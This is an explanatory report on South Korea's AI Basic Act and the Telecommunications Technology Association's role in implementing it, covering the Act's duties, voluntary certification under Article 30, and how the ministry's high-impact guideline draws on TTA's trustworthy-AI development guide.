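# TTA's role in implementing Korea's AI Basic Act

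## What the AI Basic Act requires of AI businesses

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) administers the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act supports the AI industry and imposes duties of safety, transparency and trust on businesses that offer AI. It also supports voluntary verification and certification, in which a body checks an AI system or an organisation against set criteria and attests that it meets them. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) runs one such certification scheme and wrote an influential Korean guide to developing trustworthy AI.

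TTA is Korea's standards, testing and certification body for information and communications technology. Founded in 1988, it is a non-profit association supervised by the ministry and funded by members' dues, testing fees and government projects. Before it began working on AI, it wrote Korean telecommunications standards, represented Korea in 3GPP, the international partnership behind mobile-phone standards, and tested equipment and software. The ministry, not TTA, is the regulator and can investigate a business, order it to correct something or fine it.

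The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, after a committee merged nineteen bills. According to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the chairman of the last committee to review the bill wanted to pass it first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in what the Act leaves open, came out only the day before the Act took effect, and the ministry's guidelines came out on the day it did.

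According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the National Assembly passed an act amending the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025. Parts of the amending act took effect together with the original Act, and the rest followed on 21 July 2026. The government approved a revised decree for that second stage on 14 July. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists mostly support measures in the decree: priority for AI products in public procurement and help for start-ups and groups who have difficulty using AI.

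### Who owes duties, and to whom

The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators", both defined in Article 2(7), according to Shin & Kim's overview of the final rules. An AI developer develops and provides AI, and an AI deployer offers products or services that use AI from a developer. One company can be both. Under the Act, a user is someone to whom a business provides an AI product or service. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects, whether or not they chose to use it.

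Suppose a software company builds a model that ranks job applicants, a recruitment platform sells a screening service based on it, and an employer subscribes. The software company is the developer, the platform is the deployer, and the applicants are affected persons. On the ministry's reading, as Park describes it, a business in the employer's position is a user, so the Act protects it and does not regulate it, even though people would ordinarily say it "deploys" the AI.

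Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks this is a serious mistake. Most of the duties protect users, and by Park's account only the impact assessment in Article 35 protects affected persons. Developers therefore owe protection to employers, banks and hospitals that often have more control than the developer over how the system works in practice. Park led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act, and so is not a neutral observer, but the gap in protection between users and affected persons is in the statutory text.

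The Act mostly addresses business operators in general. The ministry's decree and guidelines divide the duties between the two kinds of operator, and Park describes the division roughly as follows.

| Article | Duty | Which AI | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Advance notice that a product or service uses AI | High-impact and generative | Deployer |
| 31 | Labelling of AI output | Generative | Deployer |
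| 32 | Safety measures | Systems above a training-compute threshold | Developer |
| 33 | Checking whether a system is high-impact | Any AI on offer | Developer |
| 34 | Risk management, explanation, user protection, oversight, documentation | High-impact | Both |
| 35 | Effort to assess the impact on basic rights | High-impact | Deployer |

The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it has total annual revenue over 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services over 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea.

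### Which systems are high-impact

High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and that someone uses in one of the areas listed in Article 2(4). In the English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the areas are:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision and operation of health care services
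- medical devices, including digital ones
- safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
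- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary education

A presidential decree can add other areas.

The list describes uses of AI rather than industries. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo, whose column appeared under the byline of 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, gives the example of a car-parts manufacturer, which enters the hiring area as soon as it screens applicants with AI. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's reading of who is a mere user, and companies have reason to be confused by it. Because the words "such as" come before hiring and loans, that item could plausibly also cover promotion decisions and insurance underwriting.

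The first step of the ministry's test is whether an AI system is used in a listed area. The second is whether its possible effect is significant, which depends on how far the harm would reach, how severe and frequent it would be, and how much a person really intervenes. In hiring, for example, an AI that corrects typing errors in CVs decides nothing, while one that scores and ranks candidates in effect picks who fails. Eichen reports that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but that approving the output without real review is not enough. The weight given to human intervention varies by sector. It is not a factor for medical devices, whose status depends on the classes in a separate law on digital medical products.

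Article 33 requires the business to apply this test itself before it offers the product. If it concludes that the product is not high-impact, it still needs a written record of its reasons to show that it made the check. A business that remains unsure may ask the ministry for confirmation by applying online with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The ministry may consult an expert committee. The draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to answer, The Asia Business Daily reported. In December the ministry said that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The ministry can extend the period, so Lee advises companies to build the wait into their launch schedules. The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. A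 support desk also gives free advice but does not rule on individual systems.

### Notice and labelling

The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. Under Article 31, a deployer of generative AI must tell people in advance that a product or service is based on AI and must label its output as produced by generative AI. The advance notice requirement also applies to high-impact AI. The notice can appear on the product, in the manual, in the terms of service or at the place where the business provides the service. Neither duty applies where the use of AI is already obvious.

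Deployers can mark AI-generated content with either a label that people can perceive or one that only machines can read, such as a watermark or metadata. If they choose the machine-readable label, they must also tell the user at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content. A label in the interface is enough for output that stays inside the service, but output that users can download or share must carry its own label. Deepfakes, meaning artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality, always need a notice that people can perceive. In a video, a logo must stay on screen for the whole of the AI-generated clip. Artistic works may use a less intrusive notice.

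### Safety duties for the largest systems

Article 32 concerns a small group of developers. The final decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs, added up over the whole of training. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, likewise treats the figure as cumulative compute. According to Eichen, the system must also be state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.

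A developer whose system meets the threshold must run a risk management programme throughout the system's life, with risk assessments by a group independent of its development, business and marketing teams. It must also have a standing arrangement for handling safety incidents. It must report a serious incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, report on its first response within seven days, and report on the resolution within fifteen. The developer must send the ministry documentation of both the programme and the incident arrangement within three months of finding that its system meets the threshold. A company further down the supply chain can become subject to these duties if it changes the system substantially, for instance through fine-tuning (further training on new data) that alters the system's risks.

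### The Article 34 duties for high-impact AI

Far more businesses need to consider Article 34, which sets out five duties. Developers and deployers both have these duties, but what each must do depends on the stage it controls. The ministry explains this in a non-binding guideline for operators. Eichen's summary draws on both that guideline and the decree.

For risk management, the developer looks for risks in design, data collection, training and testing. The deployer looks for risks in use that involve vulnerable users, faulty integration or patterns of misuse. Each must name people who work independently of the development team to oversee this.

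As far as is technically feasible, a business must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline the training data. In the hiring example, the software company documents how the ranking model works and what data went into it, and the platform decides who receives an explanation, when and in what form.

To protect users, the developer tests the system across a range of scenarios and builds in error detection and an emergency stop. The deployer tests it again in its real setting, takes complaints, and gives users a way to object to a decision and seek redress.

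For human oversight, the developer sets criteria for when a person should step in and supplies the tools to do so. The deployer applies those criteria and must be able to pause, restart or switch off the system.

*Documentation.* Each business must keep records for five years of everything it has done under the other four headings, and give them to the ministry on request.

A business must also post on its website the main points of its risk management policy and organisation, its explanation plan and its user protection measures, along with the name and contact details of the person responsible for the system. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree made an exception for trade secrets.

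If the developer has already taken the required measures for risk management, explanation or user protection, the decree lets a deployer that has not materially changed the system adopt those measures and count as compliant. The deployer is always responsible for human oversight and documentation. Eichen doubts that a deployer can adopt the measures just by citing them, and expects that it will have to work them into its own procedures and add whatever its own setting requires. A deployer that fundamentally changes the system becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties. The ministry's guidance treats building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a fundamental change, which probably makes developers of many companies that consider themselves customers.

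Lee recommends that companies use the purchase contract to secure a right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents, because a deployer that relies on someone else's measures still has to prove that they exist.

### Enforcement, and the position in late 2026

The penalties are light, with fines under Article 43 capped at 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). A business can be fined only for failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A business that neglects its Article 34 duties therefore risks an order first, and a fine only if it disobeys the order.

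The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage on a national scale. The duties have applied since January 2026, and the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period.

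Businesses still have trouble working out what their duties are. By late September the support desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University quoted in that article, thinks "significant" effect is too elastic a standard to leave to ministry notices and wants it defined in binding law. In mid-November the lawyer Kang Ji-won was still criticising the Act for leaving it unclear who owes which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

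Legislators responded with nine bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, dated 8 July, would drop the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. Another would split labelling so that developers add the machine-readable mark and service providers the visible one, and a third would classify AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. More changes are likely, because in November the presidential council on AI strategy decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

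The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish them in January 2027 and has promised them by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period can also end as early as January 2027. If the guidelines are late and the ministry does not extend the grace period, businesses could face their first fines while the ministry is still revising the criteria for high-impact AI.

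## What the law says about certification and the agencies that support it

Certification is not a duty that the ministry can enforce. It is covered in Article 30 of the Act, whose title the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Most of the article sets out what the ministry may do to support certification, and only one paragraph covers what businesses should do.

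### Article 30, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 lets the minister support verification and certification that businesses, organisations and institutions carry out voluntarily. The ministry can distribute guidelines on developing AI, support research on verification and certification, help bodies build and run testing equipment, and help train specialists. The decree can add other kinds of support. The law permits the ministry to provide this support but does not require it. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* likewise describes the article as support for voluntary activity, and The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* describes it as a basis for supporting certification led by the private sector.

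TTA was already doing several of these things before the Act existed. Paragraph 1 gives the ministry a clear legal basis for funding such work but does not reserve the work for TTA.

Under paragraph 2, the ministry may offer information and administrative or financial help to small and medium-sized businesses that want certification. This could matter a good deal to start-ups, which can't pay for outside testing as easily as large companies can. Park cites a December 2025 report by the Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up network, in which start-ups complained about the burden of the Act and showed little awareness of what it required.

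Paragraph 3 comes closest to a duty. A business that provides high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand, but it does not have to succeed, and the Act does not penalize it for not trying. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists the provisions the ministry can investigate if it suspects a violation: the labelling rules in Article 31, the safety duties in Article 32 and the high-impact duties in Article 34. Article 30 is not on that list or on the firm's list of grounds for a fine.

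A certificate also does not settle whether a business has met its Article 34 duties, because nothing in Article 30 treats a certified system as compliant. A Korean business could receive a corrective order despite holding a certificate, or comply fully without one. The certificate may well be useful evidence in an investigation, but the ministry would have to decide how much weight to give it. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

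Paragraph 4 provides the main legal incentive to seek certification. When state bodies want to use high-impact AI, they must give first consideration to products and services that have passed verification or certification. For example, a city government buying software to rank job applicants must consider certified products first, though it can still choose an uncertified one. Private employers don't have this duty. Shin & Kim advised companies to prepare for certification early if they hope to sell to the state.

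Suppliers have other ways to gain an advantage in public purchasing. Article 35 tells state bodies to give similar priority to high-impact AI that has undergone an assessment of its impact on basic rights. The decree amendment that took effect in July 2026 added a confirmation scheme for AI products in procurement, which Shin & Kim described in its note on the draft. This confirmation is separate from certification under Article 30. The Act does not rank the three, so it gives little guidance to a purchasing officer choosing between a certified product and one with an impact assessment.

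The decree has limited power to change this. Article 30 of the Act lets the decree add kinds of support and arrange the help for smaller businesses. Paragraph 3 delegates nothing to the decree, so turning the effort into an obligation would probably take an amendment to the Act. The decree's detailed rules on high-impact AI are in its Articles 25, 27 and 28, which cover classification, business duties and impact assessment. Shin & Kim match these to Articles 33 to 35 of the Act.

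### Whose certificate counts

Article 30 does not create a class of approved certifiers. It does not require certifiers to be accredited or to be independent of the businesses whose systems they check. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the Act as supporting "self-verification and certification by AI-related organisations". Unless the decree or a ministry notice limits who can certify, a public buyer may have to judge for itself whether a certificate qualifies for the preference in paragraph 4.

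TTA has competitors. Kiwa's *AI•SW Safety Certification Service* advertises a certificate for AI and software that the testing and certification company offers with Testworks, an accredited testing organisation, and the Korea Information Industry Federation. Kiwa calls it the first such system in the world, which is a sales claim. The scheme shows that private certification of AI in Korea does not have to go through TTA, and nothing in the wording of Article 30 ranks TTA's certificate above Kiwa's.

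### Standards under Article 14

Certifiers need standards to certify against. Article 14 allows the minister to set, revise and withdraw standards for AI technology and to promote their use. The minister can also recommend that businesses follow a standard and support private-sector work on standards. Like those in Article 30, these are powers to encourage.

On 6 December 2023, before the Act passed, the ministry and TTA adopted a standard that sets requirements for making AI systems more trustworthy at every stage from planning and data collection to monitoring. Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023) calls it the first Korean group standard on the subject. An industry body sets a group standard for a specialised field, to protect the public or consumers or for the convenience of its members. It is not a national or international standard.

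A business can ignore a group standard without breaking the AI Basic Act. The ministry could give the standard more practical force by recommending it under Article 14, building its contents into a guideline, or paying for tests that use it. None of these steps would make the standard legally binding, but they could make it hard for a company to ignore, particularly a small one that has no legal department and wants to know what counts as sufficient effort.

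### Article 39 and TTA's legal standing

Korean ministries often hand public tasks to outside bodies. Article 39 lets the minister delegate authority within government and entrust certain tasks to outside institutions or associations, in both cases as the decree prescribes. Entrustment is more formal than an ordinary contract or research grant. For instance, Article 41 treats the staff of a body that carries out entrusted tasks as public officials for certain offences, such as bribery.

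The Act does not assign TTA any task by name. TTA's legal basis is an older statute, the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development, which provides for an association to set and distribute standards for information and communications technology. It is unclear whether the decree or any ministry notice entrusts TTA with a task under the AI Basic Act. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes two draft notices under the draft decree, one on safety measures for the largest systems and one on the responsibilities of businesses that offer high-impact AI. Such a notice would be a natural place to give TTA's work legal effect, for example by citing TTA's standard.

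Without such a provision, TTA could still have a lot of influence, but the ministry could move the work to another body without amending the Act. A business that disagreed with TTA's assessment would have no decision under the Act to appeal, only the result of a service it had chosen to use.

### How the agencies divide the work

Several other bodies have a more visible place in the Act's implementation than TTA.

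| Body | What it is | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | Regulator | Prepares the decree, issues notices and guidelines, confirms high-impact status, investigates and fines |
| AI Safety Institute | Research institute under Article 12 | Studies risks and ways to evaluate them; supports the safety duties in Article 32 |
| AI Policy Center | Body that the ministry can designate under Article 11 | Supports policy-making and work on international norms |
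| National Information Society Agency (NIA) | Agency under the ministry | Drafted the Act for the ministry; has credit for the guideline on what is high-impact; runs the amendment working group |
| Korea Software Industry Association (KOSA) | Industry association | Runs the help desk for businesses |
| TTA | Standards, testing and certification body | Sets group standards, tests and certifies |
| Private testing firms | Companies | Sell their own tests and certificates |

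The AI Safety Institute is the body most easily confused with TTA because both deal with testing. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the press release on the Act's passage, presented it as part of the new national system for AI alongside the presidential committee. Article 12 assigns it research on evaluation criteria and standards, which overlaps with TTA's work. But the Act does not make it a certifier of ordinary commercial products, and its link to Article 32 directs its work towards the few developers with very large systems. The thousands of businesses that might need to think about Article 34 are closer to TTA's usual customers.

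According to Park, the ministry assigned NIA to draft the Act and convened four successive task forces between 2020 and 2023 to help, made up mainly of practising lawyers, academics and other specialists. NIA now does the staff work on amending the Act.

The ministry has issued five guidelines and is responsible for them, whoever drafted them. The US government's International Trade Administration lists their subjects as the test for high-impact AI, the obligations of businesses, impact assessment, transparency for generative AI and the safety of advanced AI. NIA is credited with drafting the first. It is less clear who drafted the other four, which matters most for the guideline on business obligations because companies consult it on Article 34.

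The International Trade Administration also reports that the ministry operates the help desk through KOSA. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry had announced in November 2025 that a support centre would advise companies during the grace period, and it planned to use their feedback when revising the notices and guidelines. KOSA represents software companies, many of which the Act regulates. Start-ups probably find it approachable as a result, but an industry body is also collecting the questions that may shape later guidance.

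Park traces the ministry's AI work to the part of the ministry that descends from the old Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telephone carriers and later internet services and platforms. Park argues that this background made the AI Basic Act resemble telecommunications regulation. It may also help explain why the ministry turned to a telecommunications association for trustworthy AI, since the two had worked together for decades.

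### What industry and civil society asked for

Foreign companies worried that Korea would require them to pass a local certification test on top of those they already faced elsewhere. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, raised this concern most directly. According to Park, BSA asked the government in its 2025 recommendations not to make external certification or verification mandatory. It also asked the government to apply high-impact duties to whole AI systems instead of the underlying models, and to clarify which duties fall on developers and which on deployers.

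BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025), dated 2 October, opened by welcoming the Act as an important step, then recalled the industry's fear that the new duties would hold back innovation and investment. BSA restated its position to the ministry on 22 December in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025). Article 30 had already made certification voluntary, so BSA's request to keep it voluntary looks like a precaution against the decree or the guidelines introducing a requirement indirectly.

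The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another American trade group, asked for mutual recognition of transparency mechanisms, meaning notices and labels (CCIA, 2025). It argued that tailoring identical mechanisms to each country's rules would add cost and give users an inconsistent experience. The same argument could apply to certificates, and a company that had passed a comparable test abroad would surely like Korea to accept it, but that goes further than CCIA's request.

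In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, called for evaluation protocols that check whether AI systems achieve set outcomes, in place of "box-ticking paperwork". It also said the decree should clarify Article 14. The call for outcome-based evaluation is a fair challenge to any certification scheme, including TTA's, because it is much easier to check that a company has a risk management plan than to find out whether the plan works. A scheme under pressure to issue certificates may come to rely on the easier check.

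Park argues that countries wanting flexible AI rules should adopt international industry standards and keep the legal duties precise. On that view, a Korean group standard is useful mainly to the extent that it matches what companies must do elsewhere. Local standards also have some merit, because Korean law defines the high-impact areas and an international standard will not be written around them. But two separate sets of tests for the same product would be hard to justify.

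Park describes a coalition of Korean civil society groups that included the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The coalition wanted a law closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI, and issued statements every year from 2023 to 2026. In the title of the last statement, it accused the Act of turning a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission took similar positions and in 2023 called for a human rights impact assessment. The Act only requires an effort to conduct an impact assessment, as Article 30 does for certification.

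It is unclear whether the ministry ever answered BSA on certification specifically. In a January 2026 press release quoted by Park, the ministry said more generally that the Act followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Park adds that the government weighed the American companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for access to their technology. Certification remained voluntary, as BSA wanted, but this is weak evidence of BSA's influence because the Act had already made it voluntary before BSA's 2025 submissions.

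### The amendment study group

Within weeks of the Act taking effect, the government was planning to change it. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, appeared in final form in February. Park reports that Item 34 instructs the ministry to amend the Act and the rules under it.

At the end of March the ministry set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate panels for legal scholarship, industry and civil society. In September a smaller working group began drafting articles based on the discussions, according to 이 (2026) in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. This working group includes the heads of the panels and experts who can review the text clause by clause. An NIA official told 이 that where the panels disagree sharply, the group might write two or more versions of an article instead of forcing a single one. The ministry planned to pursue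 the changes in the fourth quarter, after consulting other government bodies.

이 describes an agenda that covers the disputes already under discussion, the main bills before the National Assembly, and newer subjects such as AI agents and AI in physical machines. It does not mention certification. The group could still affect Article 30 indirectly. For example, if it redraws the line between developers and deployers, it will also change who must try to get certified.

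Even a rewritten Article 30 would only set out what the ministry may support and what it expects of businesses. The legal texts cannot show whether, in practice, the ministry pays for testing, companies seek certificates or public buyers prefer certified products.

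## How TTA's development guide shaped the government guideline on high-impact AI

TTA's influence on the Act's implementation is clearest in the ministry's operator guideline on the Article 34 duties for high-impact AI. Under each of the five duties, the ministry cites TTA's development guide, a handbook of numbered requirements for building trustworthy AI.

### The development guide and the 2023 standard

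The guide goes back to the national AI ethics standards of December 2020, which the ministry followed in May 2021 with a strategy for trustworthy AI. The ministry and TTA wrote the guide because existing recommendations were too abstract to apply, according to *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI*, its entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools. TTA's researchers collected technical requirements from international standards, government policies and Korean cases. They removed the duplicates and revised the rest with planners, project leaders, professors and policymakers.

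The 2022 guide had 15 requirements and 67 verification items. A requirement is a general task, such as defending a model against attack. A verification item is a question a development team can answer about its own system, such as whether it has a policy for handling exceptions. Using the guide is voluntary.

According to Shin & Kim, three sector editions of TTA's development guide came out in 2022 and three more in 2023. An English version, *Trustworthy AI development guidebook*, arranges the requirements by stage of development, starting with planning and design and then data collection. TTA sent this version to NIST, the US standards institute, with its comments on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

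The group standard that TTA and the ministry adopted in December 2023 builds on the same work and also has 15 requirements. It adds a list of twelve characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness and privacy, and divides a system's life into eight stages, from start to retirement. It does not cover ordinary software requirements or the running of networks. Shin & Kim reports that all 15 requirements are "mandatory", a choice that reflected the high-risk areas in an AI bill then before the National Assembly. The standard is voluntary, so "mandatory" presumably means only that a company must meet all 15 requirements to claim that it meets the standard.

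### How the operator guideline uses the guide

The ministry first released its guidelines on the Act in September 2025 and finalised them after about four months of feedback, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026) dates the operator guideline to 22 January 2026 and describes it as interpretative guidance that adds no binding requirements.

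The details below come from a copy of the operator guideline on an independent website. This copy may not be the ministry's final version. Its references to Article 27 of the decree match the final numbering, but its introduction describes the Act as due to take effect in January 2026.

The ministry says it chose TTA's guide as one of its three main references because the guide is practical, suits Korean technology and industry, and follows the government's own ethics standards. It chose the NIST framework because it is voluntary and any organisation can adapt it to any kind of AI. It used the EU AI Act as the model for regulating risks before a product reaches the market, and it wants Korean companies to be ready for such rules abroad.

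The ministry's case for using TTA's guide is a little circular. It says TTA understands Korean technology, industry and regulation best but gives no evidence, and it published the guide jointly with TTA. Using the guide still made practical sense, because some Korean companies already knew it and would otherwise have had to learn a new set of requirements.

For each step, the guideline has a goal, an explanation, references to the three sources, and self-check questions. It takes its definitions of safety and robustness from TTA's guide. The ministry matches the duties to the sources as follows (the NIST references are omitted because there are too many to list).

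| Article 34 duty | Requirements in TTA's guide | Provisions of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 01 risk management; 02 AI governance; 15 explaining the scope of the service | Articles 9, 13 |
| Explanation | 05 detailed information on data; 11 model specification and explanation of results | Articles 10, 13, 50 |
| User protection | 03 planning trustworthiness tests; 06-2 defence against attacks on data; 10 defence against attacks on the model; 13 safe mode and problem alerts | Articles 9, 10, 13, 15, 26, 43, 60, 72, 86 |
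| Human oversight | 13 safe mode and problem alerts | Articles 4, 14 |
| Documentation | 04 traceability and change history | Articles 11, 12, 18; Annex IV |

An appendix links each of the guideline's 65 self-check questions to the closest verification item in TTA's guide, which has 69 items in the edition the ministry used. The questions draw on only 27 of those items, and seven questions are linked to the same one, about identifying risks and their effects.

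Some of the links are loose. One question is whether a deployer protects data with measures such as encryption and access controls. The ministry links it to a TTA item on whether the company explains the purpose of its service. A company could meet that item without using encryption.

### What the matching leaves out

Five of TTA's requirements do not appear in the matching:

- 07, removing bias from training data (nine verification items)
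- 08, checking the security and compatibility of open-source libraries (three items)
- 09, removing bias from the model (two items)
- 12, removing bias that arises when developers build the system (two items)
- 14, helping users understand explanations of the system (six items)

The main chapters of the guideline do not cite these requirements either. The appendix uses only one item from requirement 14, on whether an explanation appears in the right place and at the right time. In a separate table, the ministry marks 35 of the 69 items as related to the legal duties and the rest as unrelated. None of the 35 come from requirements 07, 08, 09 or 12.

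The ministry's explanation is that the excluded items still matter for trustworthiness but are too specific to be legal duties. 

This is hard to reconcile with the table. It lists the quite specific task of training data labelers and giving them a written guide as related, but the more general task of choosing measures to evaluate and monitor bias as unrelated.

The ministry's guideline covers open-source software and clear explanations much as TTA's guide does, but in its own words. It advises businesses to check the licences of open-source models, scan model files for malicious code, and write explanations at the user's level.

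The gap on bias is more serious. None of the 65 self-check questions mentions bias or discrimination. The ministry also left out MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias, when it selected from the NIST framework. Little on bias remains beyond a reference to the EU's rule on fair and representative training data.

The legal duty is wider than the requirements matched to it. The guideline tells businesses to identify significant risks to basic rights, and a hiring system that scores women lower because of their sex surely poses one. A business that checks only the matched requirements could answer yes to every question and still miss the main danger of its product. It would do well to add requirements 07, 09 and 12 itself.

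### A hiring system, from duty to record

The ministry's own hiring example handles bias better than its matching does. The guideline ends with a completed file for AI-Career, an invented system that reviews CVs, analyses recorded interviews and decides who passes. The file treats unfavourable results for particular groups as the main risk. For that risk, the path from the law to the company's records has four steps:

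1. **Legal duty:** Article 34 requires the company to manage risks.
2. **TTA requirement:** Requirement 01 covers risk management, and its item 01-1a asks whether the company has identified the system's risks and their effects.
3. **Self-check question:** The ministry asks whether the company analyses how severe and how frequent each risk is.
4. **Record:** The company sets out its scoring method in a risk management plan and enters its assessments in a risk register.

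The scoring method adds a severity score of 1 to 5 to a likelihood score of 1 to 5. If the system clearly disadvantages one group (severity 4) about once a quarter (likelihood 3), the total is 7, the middle of five risk levels. Large-scale structural discrimination with no known occurrence scores 5 + 1 = 6, which the file classes as low risk. This works poorly for a new product, which has no history of incidents, although the company can raise the likelihood score if similar products have caused such harm.

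AI-Career's staff also compare results by sex, age and race every month. If the gap in pass rates exceeds a set limit, which the file does not specify, they review all the results for the affected group and adjust the model. Both applicants and the employers who buy the service can ask for an explanation or a review, although most of the Act's duties protect only the employers.

The company answers yes to all 65 self-check questions, but other parts of the file are less reassuring. Men make up 65% of the training data, and the file describes no step to correct this. The system makes the final hiring decision automatically, yet its user guide forbids employers from using its output as the only ground for rejection. The fairness register has different reference numbers in the list of documents and the testing section, although the guideline calls for companies to keep their documents consistent.

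### TTA's risk matrix

As another example of how to assess risks, the guideline presents a matrix from TTA's 2024 framework for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. A company scores each risk from 1 to 3 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

- **Principle:** whether the AI works in line with its goals, respects human rights and autonomy, and reflects social values
- **Time:** whether the risk arises in the short, medium or long term
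- **Scope:** whether the risk affects individuals or small groups, a region or community, or the whole world

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a few vulnerable people, and the company scores this risk 3 for principle, 3 for time and 1 for scope, for a total of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. A minor error that reaches users all over the world could also score 9 (1 × 3 × 3), but the company would need to respond to the two risks very differently.

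Multiplying the scores also assumes that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1, when the scores only put the levels in order. A risk with scores of 3, 1 and 1 has a product of 3 and ranks below a risk with scores of 2, 2 and 1, whose product is 4. If TTA had numbered the same three levels 1, 2 and 5, the first risk would have a product of 5 and rank above the second, whose product would still be 4.

The matrix has no scale for likelihood, so a company that used only the matrix could not answer the ministry's question about how often a risk occurs. The matrix can still help a team discuss a risk, provided the team keeps the three separate scores alongside the total.

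### From following the guide to complying with the law

TTA wrote a more detailed comparison with the ministry's support and in consultation with NIST, which hosts it (NIST, 2024). It compares the 67 items in the 2023 general edition of TTA's guide with the 72 subcategories of the NIST framework. Four TTA items have no equivalent in the framework, and 19 subcategories have no equivalent in the guide, including those on retiring a system safely, planning how to monitor it after release, and assessing its environmental impact. The 2023 edition also numbers its requirements differently from the operator guideline, with traceability as requirement 14 rather than requirement 04.

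The items that the comparison matches across the two documents cover the same topic, but they may call for different actions. One TTA question is whether a company has considered human intervention for decisions with large effects and high uncertainty. The comparison pairs it with GOVERN 3.2, which calls for policies and procedures that define who is responsible for overseeing AI. A company that considered human intervention and decided against it could truthfully answer yes to TTA's question without having any such policies.

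The number of matches does not measure strictness either. NIST's subcategory on explaining and documenting a model, MEASURE 2.9, matches eleven TTA items, mostly because TTA divides the topic more finely. The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI has a similar map showing where other frameworks complement its steps. The OECD cautions that the practical examples in the guidance are not a comprehensive checklist.

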